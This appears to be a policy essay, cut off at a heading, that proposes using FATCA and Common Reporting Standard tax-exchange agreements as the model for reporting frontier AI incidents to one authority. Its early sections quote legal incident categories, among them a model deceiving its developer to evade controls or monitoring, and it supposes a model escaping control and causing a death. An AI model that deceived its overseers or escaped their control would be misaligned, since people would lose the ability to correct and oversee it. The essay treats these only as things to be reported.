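# FATCA agreements and automatic tax exchange as a model for reporting frontier AI incidents once

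## What a report-once channel is and why AI developers might want one

In a report-once channel, a firm files one report with one authority, which passes it to the others entitled to it. Tax administrations run two well-known ones. Under agreements that carry out the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), a 2010 US law, a French bank with an American customer reports the account to the French tax authority, which sends the data to the United States. The Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up in 2014, provides for similar exchanges among many jurisdictions.

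Companies that build the most powerful AI models have nothing comparable. California and the European Union already require them to report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. Suppose that in spring 2027 a model sold in all four places escapes its developer's control and someone dies. The developer would have to file separate reports with California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's Department of Financial Services and the European AI Office, which supervises such models for the EU, according to an overview that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, updated in July 2026. It would also have to report to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The deadlines for these five offices range from three to fifteen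 days. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, so the number of offices may grow.

People disagree about how bad this is. Omaar (2026), in *New York’s AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation*, complained of duplicate filings and pointed out that meeting one state's requirements does not satisfy the other's. To Dunne (2026), the California, New York and Illinois laws look like a deliberately coordinated set with shared scope and definitions. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, likewise welcomed the three laws as a move towards a common baseline in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

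The statutes partly support each of these views. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lists the same four items for an incident report as California does: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Copying four answers from one form to another is little work for a large company. Omaar's more striking examples, New York's fees and ownership disclosures, have nothing to do with incidents, and no reporting channel would remove them. A report-once channel would probably help more by reducing the work a developer's lawyers have to do during an emergency. They must decide separately under each law whether the event qualifies and when the time allowed for filing began, and they must remember every office that needs a correction when the first account turns out to be wrong.

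Nobody appears to have published a proposal to model AI incident reporting on the tax agreements, so critics have not yet had a chance to examine the comparison that follows.

### Frontier developers and AI incidents

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models using more computing power than a threshold set in law. California's statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in training, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A company can become a frontier developer by starting a run that it intends to take past the threshold. New York and Illinois use the same figure. The EU looks at models above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as much, with some discretion in either direction. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties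 in the American states, but in California and New York smaller frontier developers must also report incidents.

In ordinary speech an AI incident is any event in which an AI system does harm or nearly does. The laws are far narrower. California's term is "critical safety incident", and it covers four things:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
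- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic" means contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

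The EU's counterpart is the "serious incident". Most large developers have signed the EU Code of Practice to show compliance with the AI Act. In METR's summary of the code, serious incidents include serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

These categories only partly overlap. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the theft is a serious incident in Europe but not a critical safety incident in California. If a model deceives its developer and harms no one, that may count in California, but nothing in METR's list of European incident types plainly covers it. So the European AI Office could learn of a theft from a San Francisco company that is never reported to California's emergency office. Closing such gaps seems a better reason for a channel than saving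 paperwork, though one problem is that California would receive reports its law gives it no right to demand.

### One form, one entry point, one legal effect

"One report" can mean one form, one place to send it, or one filing that meets several legal duties. Each can exist without the others, and proposals for simpler reporting often provide only one, so they deliver less than advertised.

A shared form is the easiest to get. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers one with 29 criteria that countries can adapt to their own policies and laws. If every government adopted it, a developer would describe an incident in the same terms everywhere but would still have to file as many reports as before. California and New York are already roughly in that position, since they ask for four identical items.

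A shared entry point is a single place to file reports. The European Commission proposed one in November 2025 for cybersecurity incidents and data breaches, under the motto "report once, share many". ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run a platform that routes a company's notice to the right authorities. *EU proposes single-entry point for cyber incident reporting*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, points out that the Commission would leave the underlying reporting duties unchanged, with their different deadlines, thresholds and contents. One EU law requires a first notice within 24 hours, and the same package would give companies 96 hours to report a data breach under another. A company might well still end up filing several times through the same platform.

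France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected to the single entry point itself. In the Council of the European Union's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (March 2026), they argued that national response teams had spent years earning the trust of the companies that come to them for help, and that a central store of 27 countries' weaknesses would be a serious security risk. They wanted governments to align deadlines, templates and definitions before anyone built a portal. The member states accepted much of this. In October 2026 they agreed a negotiating position with an entry point in each country and an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, added that the position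 includes provisions towards a harmonised framework and on cross-border notification. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position.

The tax channels have no central portal for banks either. Each bank files with the tax authority in its own country, so the six governments' worry about moving companies away from familiar national bodies does not apply to the tax model. Their point about deadlines and definitions is still a problem for it, because forwarding a report quickly does not help a recipient whose law requires different information.

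The remaining element, legal effect, saves a firm from a second duty. A rule of deemed compliance treats a firm as having met one government's requirement because it met another's. All three American state laws contain such a rule, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes. A state agency may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated federal standard, the state treats its own reporting requirement as met for as long as the developer follows that standard. A developer that breaks the federal standard also breaks state law.

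These rules defer only to federal standards. Complying with one can satisfy California, but complying with New York's law or reporting to the European AI Office cannot. There is also no federal standard to designate yet; Morrison Foerster noted in September 2026 that Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI framework. New York requires developers to send it a copy of any federal report when they file it, so a developer there would meet one set of requirements but still send its report to two governments.

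FATCA's intergovernmental agreements contain all three elements. They list the data to be reported, name the authority that receives it, and provide that a bank which reports to that authority has satisfied American law, as long as the bank's government meets its own obligations under the agreement.

### Authorities and kinds of exchange

The home authority is the one that receives a firm's report first and forwards it. In tax, this is the authority of the place where the account is held, whatever the customer's nationality. The choice is less obvious for an AI developer, because its headquarters may be in one state, its data centre in another, and the harm in a third.

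A competent authority is the government body that a state names to send and receive information under an exchange agreement. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters* (2011) explains that any body a state designates and lists in an annex to the treaty is competent. The drafters left the choice to each state because governments are organised too differently for a uniform rule. AI incident reporting needs the same flexibility because the current recipients of reports include an emergency office, a financial regulator and an attorney general.

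Authorities can exchange information in several ways, three of which matter here. In exchange on request, one authority asks another about a particular case. In spontaneous exchange, an official finds information that another country would probably want and sends it unasked. In automatic exchange, authorities regularly send a fixed set of data without a request for each case, after agreeing on the items and the procedure. The Council of Europe's commentary associates automatic exchange with bulk data on many cases of the same type, where standard forms with number codes make translation unnecessary. According to the commentary, spontaneous exchange is often more effective than automatic exchange because a tax official has selected the details during an audit or investigation.

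AI incidents fit awkwardly into this scheme. Exchange on request would not work, because an authority cannot ask about an incident it has never heard of. Frontier incidents should also be rare and unlike one another, so a report of one is more like the individually selected information in a spontaneous exchange than a row in a bank's yearly file. State laws currently treat the reports that way. California's officials may pass them to the federal government and to appropriate state agencies, and New York's office may pass them to other governmental entities, but both have discretion over whether to do so. A report-once channel could not rely on that discretion. If the EU excused a developer from filing in Brussels, it would need to receive the forwarded report every time, even if an official in Sacramento or Albany thought it unimportant. The channel would have to apply the standing obligation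 of automatic exchange to individual reports written in prose.

### From FATCA to the Common Reporting Standard

Congress enacted FATCA on 18 March 2010 as part of a jobs bill. According to The Tax Adviser's *Treasury Releases FATCA Model Intergovernmental Agreement* (2012), foreign financial institutions must tell the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, about accounts that US taxpayers hold directly or through foreign entities. Institutions that do not report face a 30 percent withholding tax on certain US payments.

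Many banks could not comply with FATCA without breaking the law at home. Accounting Today's *Treasury Signs FATCA Agreement* mentioned complaints abroad about violations of bank secrecy, and data protection and privacy laws were also obstacles. FATCA required the bank to ask the customer to waive the foreign law that prevented reporting. A customer who refused became "recalcitrant" and faced penalties that could include closure of the account. Banks therefore had to settle a conflict between two legal systems by putting pressure on their own customers.

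The U.S. Treasury Department's *Joint Statement from the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom* outlined a solution on 8 February 2012. The six governments acknowledged that banks might be legally unable to comply with FATCA, and observed that its aim was to obtain reports, not to collect the withholding tax. Each partner country would pursue legislation requiring its banks to identify American accounts and report them to its own authorities, which would automatically send the information to the United States. In return, the United States would accept those reports in place of direct ones, stop requiring each bank to sign a separate agreement with the IRS, and lift the withholding. It also promised to send its partners the same kind of information about their residents' accounts in American banks.

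A bank that gives customer data to a foreign government on that government's orders may be breaking its own country's law. The conflict largely disappears when the bank's own country passes a law requiring it to report to the domestic tax authority instead. Tax treaties already provided for the two governments to exchange information.

On 26 July 2012 the Treasury published a model intergovernmental agreement (IGA) along these lines, which it had developed with the five European governments. The version in which banks report to their own government became known as Model 1. Cleary Gottlieb, in *United States and G5 Countries Release Model Intergovernmental Agreement Addressing Tax Evasion* (2012), expected it to eliminate or substantially reduce conflicts with local secrecy and privacy law. It had a reciprocal form, under which the United States also sends data, and a nonreciprocal form, under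 which the United States only receives data (Schreiber, *US releases model intergovernmental agreement to fight tax evasion*, 2012).

The origin of the FATCA agreements is a little discouraging for AI. Governments negotiated in 2012 because their banks had to choose between American penalties and breaking domestic law, and duplicate paperwork was a side issue. Critics of the AI laws describe nothing as painful as that. Omaar complains about repetition and cost, which legislators can tolerate for a long time.

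The CRS may be the closer precedent, because it grew from many governments wanting the same information about their own residents. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Joint Communique by France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States*, which accompanied the model agreement, had already promised work with the OECD on common standards. FATCA then led governments that had refused to exchange taxpayer information to shift their position, according to International Tax Review's *Global FATCA coming soon to a country near you*, which also reports that the five European countries planned a pilot that built on FATCA and that the OECD was working on its own solution. On 6 May 2014, all OECD members and other countries, including China and Brazil, adopted a declaration on automatic exchange, which the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council* cites. The CRS dates from the same year.

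### What a designer has to settle

Anyone who wants to build such a channel for AI first has to understand what banks send under the tax-reporting system and when, what happens if a government fails to pass it on, and what the system has achieved for its cost. Banks report on their customers, but an AI developer would report on itself, so the designer also needs to look at the tax reports that multinational companies file about themselves.

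The next step is to list the AI duties in force, since a channel can only replace filings that somebody owes. That list determines what a common form must contain. Once the form is set, the designer can choose the home authority and draft the rule that makes one filing count elsewhere. That rule is likely to be the hardest part to get through a legislature. The designer then has to address confidentiality, because a report about a stolen or deceptive model could help the next attacker, and every forwarding adds another office that might leak it. The last step is to run a single incident through the design, compare the result with the separate filings it would replace, and see whether the developer and the authorities are better off.

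## How a FATCA Model 1 report gets from a foreign bank to the IRS

Suppose an American citizen, born in Ohio, lives in Leeds and keeps her savings at a British bank. On 1 January 2026 the bank pays interest into her account. The IRS will eventually learn about that interest, although the bank never sends the IRS a report on her. The process follows a standard text, the US Treasury's *Model 1A IGA Reciprocal, Preexisting TIEA or DTC* (2014). The title means that both governments send data and already have a tax treaty or information exchange agreement that lets them do so. Britain signed its agreement in 2012, before this version of the text, so some details differ, but the route is the same.

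### What the bank does at home

Article 2 of the agreement requires each government to obtain the data and send it every year, but a government needs domestic law to oblige its banks to report. *The International Tax Compliance Regulations 2015*, which took effect in Britain that April, require banks to check accounts, report them and use an electronic return system. For a bank in Britain, FATCA is therefore mostly a matter of British law, which HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, enforces.

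The bank does have to register directly with the IRS, which it does online, and it receives a Global Intermediary Identification Number (GIIN). According to the IRS's *FATCA registration and FFI list*, the number has 19 characters, which identify the institution, its place in a corporate group, its type and its country. A stand-alone British bank's number ends in SL.826, where SL means a single institution and 826 is the code for the United Kingdom. The IRS publishes a list of all registered institutions, and a bank that drops off it faces problems described below.

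Next the bank has to find its American customers. It looks for signs such as a US birthplace, though these are not conclusive. According to KPMG's *United Kingdom* (2025), a bank does not have to report an older, smaller account with a US birthplace on file if it has certain documents, including the customer's own statement that they are neither a US citizen nor a US tax resident. The saver in Leeds cannot truthfully sign that statement, so the bank must report her account.

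If a bank follows the prescribed checks and still fails to identify an American, the account does not count as reportable, and the bank has not broken the agreement. AI developers would probably want similar protection for incidents they looked for properly and missed. Regulators may be less willing to grant it, because an undetected theft of model weights can do much more damage than an unreported savings account.

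The bank then reports the items in Article 2 for each American account. The Leeds saver's record contains her name, address and US taxpayer number, the account number, the bank's name and identifying number, the balance at the end of 2026, and the total interest for the year. That total includes the payment of 1 January, which the record does not list separately. If she had an investment account, the bank would also report dividends, other income and the gross proceeds of any sales. If a non-American company held the account, the bank would name the Americans who controlled the company.

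Governments phased these items in, starting with only identities and balances for 2014. Most income figures followed for 2015, and gross proceeds for 2016. The Treasury and its partners had a working exchange before they asked banks for figures that are harder to compile. It seems sensible to start an AI incident channel the same way.

### Why the data can take 21 months

Under Article 3, a government must send each year's data within nine months of the end of that year, so data for 2026 are due by 30 September 2027. The IRS may therefore not learn of interest the bank paid on 1 January 2026 until 21 months later.

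Tax authorities can tolerate a 21-month delay because the IRS uses the banks' figures to check taxpayers' returns, and someone who left out interest still owes the tax two years later. That delay is more than 40 times the longest deadline in the AI incident laws.

Almost all of the delay comes from collecting a whole year's data before sending any of it. Very little is technical. The IRS's *Competent Authority Arrangement* with Ireland, which sets out procedures that the main agreement leaves open, treats American account data as received on the day the Irish authority successfully uploads the file. An AI incident channel could drop the yearly cycle and keep the rest of the system.

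### How the file travels

The IRS needs to read millions of fields by machine, so it publishes a schema, a template in the data language XML that fixes what each field contains and where it goes. Under the Irish arrangement, the IRS posts changes to the schema on its website, with advance notice when feasible, and the two authorities expect to work together on them. The IRS can control the schema this way because it is the main recipient of the reports. AI offices in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels would first have to agree on who may change a shared schema.

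The IRS schema also allows corrections, since reports can be marked corrected, void or amended as well as new or nil. If the British bank finds an error after HMRC has forwarded its data, it can correct the record through HMRC. Under the Irish arrangement, the home authority should then forward an amended report as soon as practicable. An AI developer that now has to correct its report with up to five offices might value making corrections through one office more than making a single first filing.

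HMRC's file then goes through the International Data Exchange Service (IDES), which opened in January 2015. A contractor runs it for the IRS. In a privacy assessment, the IRS (2026) gives the steps:

1. The sender signs the file digitally, compresses it, encrypts it with a 256-bit key and packs it into an archive.
2. IDES scans the package for viruses and checks its encryption, names and contents. If a check fails, IDES deletes the package and alerts the sender, who must correct it and send it again.
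3. IDES puts a valid package in the recipient's inbox and sends an alert.
4. The recipient has seven days to start the download and 24 hours to finish it. After that IDES deletes the file, and nobody can restore it.

The contractor cannot open the encrypted files. This is relevant to six EU governments' objection that a single entry point for cyber incidents would gather every country's weaknesses in one store. A shared service can carry reports without keeping them or being able to read them, though the offices at either end still hold readable copies.

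Within 15 days, the receiving authority should tell the sender whether it could process the file. The notice need not assess whether the data are adequate. Under the arrangement, data sent from the IRS to Ireland count as received once they are available for download, even if no Irish official has downloaded them. Combined with the seven-day limit, this rule could let a government formally receive a file and lose it without ever opening it. Losing a yearly tax file does little harm because it can be resent, but a channel for reports that a model has escaped its developer's control would need a duty officer who confirms having read each report.

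A tax authority that does not want to build its own system for collecting reports can choose a variant that the IRS calls Model 1 Option 2. Banks upload their files to IDES, the home authority reviews them there, and IDES releases them to the IRS only after that authority approves. A small state office that expects perhaps one AI incident a year could reasonably prefer this to building a portal.

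### What the bank gets in return

In exchange, the United States treats the bank as complying with FATCA if the bank and its government meet the conditions in Article 4. The bank must register, identify its American accounts and report them to its own government, and it has some smaller duties concerning payments to institutions outside the system. The government must meet its obligations under Articles 2 and 3 with respect to that bank. As long as the IRS receives the data, the bank also does not have to withhold tax from a customer who refuses to cooperate or close that customer's account.

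A bank that does not comply faces 30 percent withholding on many payments from US sources, including interest and dividends, according to the Congressional Research Service. If it receives $10 million a year in interest on American bonds, it would lose $3 million. The payer deducts the money before it leaves the United States, so the IRS can collect it without help from a foreign court or government.

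*Should the United States Adopt CRS?*, an essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, explains that an agreement substantially reduced this risk for a country's compliant banks. AI regulators have no comparable leverage. They can penalise a developer that does business in their territory, but they do not control payments that the developer cannot do without. A government that wanted others to join an AI channel would probably have to offer them something, such as reports they would not otherwise get.

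A bank's protection from withholding depends partly on its government, so a bank could do everything correctly and still fail the conditions if its tax authority did not forward the file. Even then, under Article 4, the United States does not impose the withholding until it has classified the bank as a "nonparticipating financial institution", which takes a long procedure under Article 5. Some risk remains, because under the Irish arrangement the IRS may find significant non-compliance regardless of whether the bank or its government caused the failure. A developer's lawyers would have good reason to resist the same clause in an AI agreement, since a company cannot make a public agency forward a report.

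### When a report is wrong or missing

Article 5 separates minor errors from significant non-compliance. HMRC's *IEIM405020*, a page of its staff manual, lists missing fields, corrupted data and incompatible formats as possible minor errors. The IRS may contact a British bank directly about such errors but usually goes through HMRC, and the bank must always resubmit through HMRC. Any penalty is imposed under British law. Penalties are not automatic, and HMRC charges none if the bank has a reasonable excuse, according to *IEIM405100*.

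Significant non-compliance includes failing to report American accounts. Uncorrected minor errors can also count, though under the Irish arrangement the IRS would ordinarily wait at least 120 days and consult the other authority before deciding that they do. Once the IRS gives formal notice, the home authority has to use its domestic powers against the bank. If the problem remains after 18 months, the United States treats the bank as nonparticipating. The IRS can then remove it from the public list, and the 30 percent withholding applies.

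These periods add up. Suppose HMRC forwards the 2026 data on 30 September 2027, the Leeds bank's portion is corrupted, and the IRS reports the error on 15 October. On the Irish timetable, the IRS would not ordinarily classify the error as significant before 12 February 2028. The bank would then have until August 2029 to correct it, more than three and a half years after the interest payment.

A slow procedure is reasonable when the penalty could cripple a bank and the missing data concern old income. AI authorities could also have the recipient complain to the home authority, which would deal with the firm under its own law. But they would need shorter time limits, because if a developer leaves out how thieves obtained a model's weights, the recipient needs the answer within days.

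The British and American texts also differ slightly on who decides that a bank has failed to comply. Under the model agreement, the United States decides. HMRC's *IEIM401300* says that the IRS makes the classification, but only for significant non-compliance with British legislation that a British bank has not addressed to HMRC's satisfaction. The difference would matter only if HMRC were satisfied and the IRS were not. Two AI authorities could easily disagree similarly about whether a developer's account of an incident is complete, so their agreement should name which one decides.

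Either government can end the agreement by written notice. Termination takes effect on the first day of the month after 12 months have passed, so notice given on 10 March 2027 would end the agreement on 1 April 2028. The bank would then lose the Article 4 protection and presumably face the original FATCA rules again, along with the conflict between American and domestic law that the agreement was meant to remove. The notice period gives banks and legislators time to prepare.

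### Model 2: reporting straight to the IRS

According to *Should the United States Adopt CRS?*, most countries with FATCA agreements chose Model 1. In early 2015, ThinkAdvisor's *IRS International Data Exchange Service Open for FATCA Filings* listed seven jurisdictions that had chosen Model 2 instead: Austria, Bermuda, Chile, Hong Kong, Japan, Moldova and Switzerland. Under *Model 2 IGA, Preexisting TIEA or DTC* (2014), a bank reports directly to the IRS, and its government's main job is to direct and enable it to do so.

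Model 2 still relies on customer consent, which Model 1 made unnecessary. A bank must make consent to reporting a condition of opening a new American account. For accounts that existed on 30 June 2014, it asks customers for consent. If they refuse, the bank sends the IRS only aggregate figures for their accounts. The IRS can use those figures to ask the bank's government for details of all these accounts, and the government has six months to supply them.

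If the government has not delivered the information after six months, a Model 2 bank must treat the accounts as belonging to uncooperative customers, and withhold tax where American regulations require it, until the government delivers. The bank also has only 12 months to correct significant non-compliance, compared with 18 under Model 1. Model 1 protects banks more in both respects, which may partly explain why more countries chose it.

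Switzerland is trying to switch to Model 1. Its government adopted a negotiating mandate in October 2014 and signed an agreement in June 2024, according to the State Secretariat for International Finance's *FATCA agreement* (2026). At the signing, the Swiss government's *Switzerland and United States agree on mutual exchange of financial account data* (2024) gave 2027 as the expected start. The date then slipped to 2028, and in June 2026 to 1 January 2029 at the earliest, as KPMG's *Switzerland* (2026) reported. If that date holds, the switch will come more than 14 years after the mandate.

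AI incident reporting today resembles Model 2 without the agreement, because each developer reports directly to every authority with jurisdiction over it. Formal agreements between governments to accept direct filing with one another's offices could remove legal obstacles, but developers would still have to make as many filings as before. The Swiss delays also suggest that governments should not adopt direct filing as a stopgap and expect to replace it soon.

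### What the United States sends back

The two lists of data in Article 2 of the reciprocal agreement are far from equal.

| Information | Sent by the partner country | Sent by the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder's name, address and tax number | Yes | Yes |
| People who control a company that holds the account | Yes, if American | No |
| Year-end balance | Yes | No |
| Interest on deposits | Yes | Only for individuals who earn more than $10 a year |
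| Dividends on investments | Yes | Only from US sources |
| Other investment income | Yes | Only from US sources, where US law already requires reporting |
| Gross proceeds from sales | Yes | No |

If the Leeds saver moves £400,000 into an account that pays no interest, HMRC still sends her name and balance to the IRS. If a British resident keeps $400,000 in a New York current account that pays no interest, the IRS sends HMRC nothing, because the account doesn't earn the $10 of interest that would make it reportable. If the same person owns the New York account through a Caribbean company, HMRC does not learn who the owner is.

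The US Treasury's *Model Intergovernmental Agreement to Improve Tax Compliance and to Implement FATCA* is the nonreciprocal form, and a partner that signs it gets no account data back. Under a reciprocal agreement, the two authorities exchange data only after each is satisfied with the other's safeguards.

In Article 6, the United States acknowledges that the two sides need to reach "equivalent levels" of exchange, and commits to pursue new regulations and to advocate and support legislation to get there. An administration that asks Congress for such a law has done what Article 6 requires, even if Congress refuses. The Tax Adviser linked this commitment to a proposal in President Obama's budget. The governments were also to meet before the end of 2016 to amend the agreement in light of progress.

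As far as the published record shows, the promised equal exchange of information has not happened. The Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA)* found that the IRS receives more information about Americans' foreign accounts than other countries receive about their residents' American accounts. Partner countries had little power to insist on equality because their banks needed immediate relief from withholding, so they accepted a statement of intent in return for a firm obligation of their own.

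An AI channel between California and the EU would also be lopsided, because many of the largest developers have their headquarters in California and most reports would go from there to Brussels. Californian officials might ask what they gain from forwarding them. The tax experience suggests that they should have the agreement list what Brussels must send and by when, rather than rely on a promise to seek the necessary powers later.

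### Why a global bank still files in many countries

"Report once" is a slightly misleading description of tax reporting, because Article 1 treats each branch of a bank as belonging to the country where it is located. A British bank's Dublin branch therefore reports to the Irish tax authority, and an Irish bank's London branch reports to HMRC.

The identification numbers follow the same rule. The IRS's *FATCA* guidance gives the example of a bank with its head office and one branch in Country X and two branches in Country Y. The office and branch in Country X share one number, and the two branches in Country Y share another.

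A British bank with branches in Dublin, Tokyo and New York reports its American customers in Britain to HMRC and those in Dublin to the Irish authority. If Japan is still under Model 2, the Tokyo branch reports directly to the IRS. The New York branch counts as an American institution and reports certain accounts of foreign residents to the IRS, so HMRC can receive data on a British resident's account at a British bank through the IRS. The bank therefore has four reporting relationships and does not report only once.

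Under Model 1, the bank files at home and doesn't have to file again with the customer's government. Its Dublin branch, for example, can have American customers without sending a separate account report to the IRS. Under FATCA alone this saves little work, since only one foreign government wants the data, but it saves more as more governments want information about their own residents.

The branch rule works because a bank normally keeps each account on the books of one branch, so two home authorities are seldom entitled to the same record. But an AI developer's offices in London and San Francisco may both work on a model that escapes. If lawmakers copied the rule literally, the developer could have to report the same incident to two home authorities, which would then have to work out whether the reports described one escape or two.

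## How the Common Reporting Standard extends exchange to more than a hundred jurisdictions

Under FATCA, foreign banks' data all go to one country, so each new partner needs only one new agreement, whereas any participant in the CRS may want data from any other. By December 2025, 116 jurisdictions (countries, or territories with their own tax authorities) had begun to exchange account data automatically, and 13 more had committed to begin by 2028, according to the OECD (2025).

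The jurisdictions all sign the same text, fill in the same template and connect to the same transmission system. A newcomer does each of these things once, however many partners it has. If every pair of the 116 jurisdictions negotiated its own agreement and file format, there would be 6,670 agreements (116 × 115 ÷ 2). Each tax authority would have to maintain 115 of them and prepare up to 115 kinds of file every year.

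A common text would save AI regulators far less negotiation, at least at first. California, New York, Illinois and the EU make six pairs, and adding Michigan and Massachusetts would make 15. Officials could negotiate six agreements separately if they had to. A common text would mostly help governments that join later, since they could sign it without reopening every term.

### From treaty to file transfer

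The legal right to exchange comes from the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters, a 1988 treaty of the OECD and the Council of Europe. By 2023, 146 jurisdictions had adopted it (OECD, 2023). Article 6 allows automatic exchange between parties that agree to it. The Convention's confidentiality rules bind whoever receives the data.

Tax authorities settled the remaining details in the *Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement on Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information*. It sets the same nine-month deadline as FATCA and covers similar data, plus the customer's date and place of birth. Because the underlying treaty already existed, the first exchanges could begin in September 2017, three years after the OECD drew up the standard. AI regulators would start without this advantage, since no treaty appears to entitle California's emergency office and the European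 AI Office to send each other incident reports.

Neither text binds a bank directly, so each jurisdiction also needs domestic law. In Belize, a single statute, the National Assembly of Belize's *Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters (Amendment) Act 2017* (2017), gives effect to the Convention's exchange obligations, the multilateral agreement and the CRS. Britain uses the 2015 regulations that also require its banks to report under FATCA. HMRC's *Notice made under regulation 1(3)(b) of the International Tax Compliance Regulations 2015* (2026) refers banks to two published lists, one of jurisdictions to which Britain sends data and one of those that have arrangements to send data to Britain.

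The files follow a common XML schema. The OECD based it on the FATCA schema and kept some of the older fields, including one for nationality, according to the OECD guidance in BearingPoint's *CRS XML user guide* (2022). CRS files omit nationality because the CRS is based on tax residence.

Tax authorities send the files through the Common Transmission System (CTS), which opened in September 2017. The OECD's *Common Transmission System Request for Information* (2023) put its traffic at about 150,000 transmissions a year among 110 tax authorities. Like IDES, the American exchange service for FATCA, the CTS carries encrypted files that it cannot read and keeps them only as long as the transfer requires. A setting called an authorised transmission stops an authority from sending a type of data to a jurisdiction unless the two have an agreement to exchange it.

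The CTS can carry 25 types of tax information, from bulk yearly files to single requests about one taxpayer, so a similar system could handle occasional AI incident reports. But it connects one sender with only one recipient at a time. In 2023 the OECD was asking suppliers whether a later version could send to several recipients at once. This would make little difference to yearly account files, because their contents differ for every recipient, but it would help an office in Sacramento that had to send the same incident report to Albany, Springfield and Brussels within hours.

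### How two jurisdictions start exchanging

Signing the multilateral agreement does not by itself start the exchange of information. Armenia signed in January 2024 and intended to exchange by September 2025. Albania signed in October 2014 and intended to exchange by September 2018, according to the OECD's *Signatories of the Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement* (2025).

Before it can exchange, a jurisdiction has to notify the agreement's secretariat at the OECD of six things:

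- that it has laws to apply the CRS, and the dates from which they apply;
- whether it will only send data and receive none;
- how it will transmit and encrypt files;
- any safeguards it requires for personal data;
- that it has adequate confidentiality measures, with a completed questionnaire;
- the jurisdictions with which it wants to exchange.

Two authorities become partners only when each has listed the other. If one country lists another in March and the second lists the first in June, the agreement takes effect between them in June, provided the Convention is in force for both. Partners must exchange data for a given year only if both had the necessary reporting laws for that year.

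National lists of partners therefore differ. Germany's provisional list for 2026 had 123 jurisdictions, including seven newcomers, according to the tax information service Orbitax in *Germany Publishes List of Jurisdictions for Exchange of Financial Account Information*. The final list had 118 and kept only three of the newcomers (Rwanda, Senegal, and Trinidad and Tobago), according to Orbitax's *Germany Publishes Final List of Jurisdictions for Exchange of Financial Account Information*. Cameroon, one of the four newcomers dropped, was on Belgium's list of 122, which the tax news service RegFollower described in May. The Bahamas had only 73 active relationships in March 2026, according to Orbitax's *Bahamas Updates CRS Activation List*.

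Some jurisdictions choose to send data without receiving any, for example because they have no income tax. Two such jurisdictions exchange nothing with each other, so the number of active pairs must be well below 6,670.

An authority can also suspend exchange with a single partner by written notice, with immediate effect. Grounds include breaches of confidentiality, late or inadequate data, and exemptions for banks or accounts that defeat the purpose of the standard. At least one participant interrupted transfers to a partner while the Global Forum, which oversees the CRS, investigated a possible security incident, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Security concerns relating to CRS data transmission* (2025). That source is a letter from a law firm that has long criticised the system.

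Activating exchange one pair of jurisdictions at a time would suit AI regulators, because California and the EU could begin without waiting for New York or Illinois. Developers would have to know which pairs were active, since a report filed in California might replace one in the EU but not one in New York. For tax, the OECD's *Automatic Exchange of Information* page shows which jurisdictions send information to which, on what legal basis and, where appropriate, from what date. An AI channel would need a similar public list from its first day, reliable enough for a lawyer to consult during an incident.

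### How one bank's report becomes many files

FATCA requires the bank in Leeds to look for American customers, while the CRS requires it to establish where each customer is resident for tax. The American saver who lives in Leeds is resident in Britain, so the CRS does not require the bank to report her account. Another customer has retired to Lyon and is resident in France, so the bank reports that account to HMRC with the country code FR.

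HMRC receives such reports from every British bank and sorts the records by country code. Records marked FR go in a file for France and those marked CA in one for Canada, so the bank does not have to deal with either country. Each file has an identifier made up of the sender's code, the year, the recipient's code and a unique number. In the OECD's example, FR2013CA123456789 is a French file for Canada with data for 2013.

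If a customer is resident in two countries, the OECD recommends that the home authority send a record to both and show both country codes in each record, so that the two tax authorities can see they may have competing claims. The home authority may instead show each country only that country's code. If a bank has no documents establishing where a customer lives, the OECD advises the bank to use its own country's code, and the home authority does not send the record abroad.

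The schema also has a nil message, which means there is nothing to report. A bank can use it to show that it checked its customers and found no reportable accounts, and one tax authority can send it to another. Nil messages would be valuable for AI incidents, which should be so rare that a recipient might hear nothing for a year. Without an occasional nil message, officials in Brussels could not tell whether California had had no incidents or had stopped forwarding reports.

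Tax authorities can sort records easily because one field, the account holder's tax residence, determines which country receives each record. An AI incident report has no equivalent field. A stolen model may matter to every government in whose territory people use it, and possibly to others. The home authority would need either a rule that sends every report to every partner or an official who can quickly decide where each report goes, with a deputy on duty at weekends.

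### When a file is wrong

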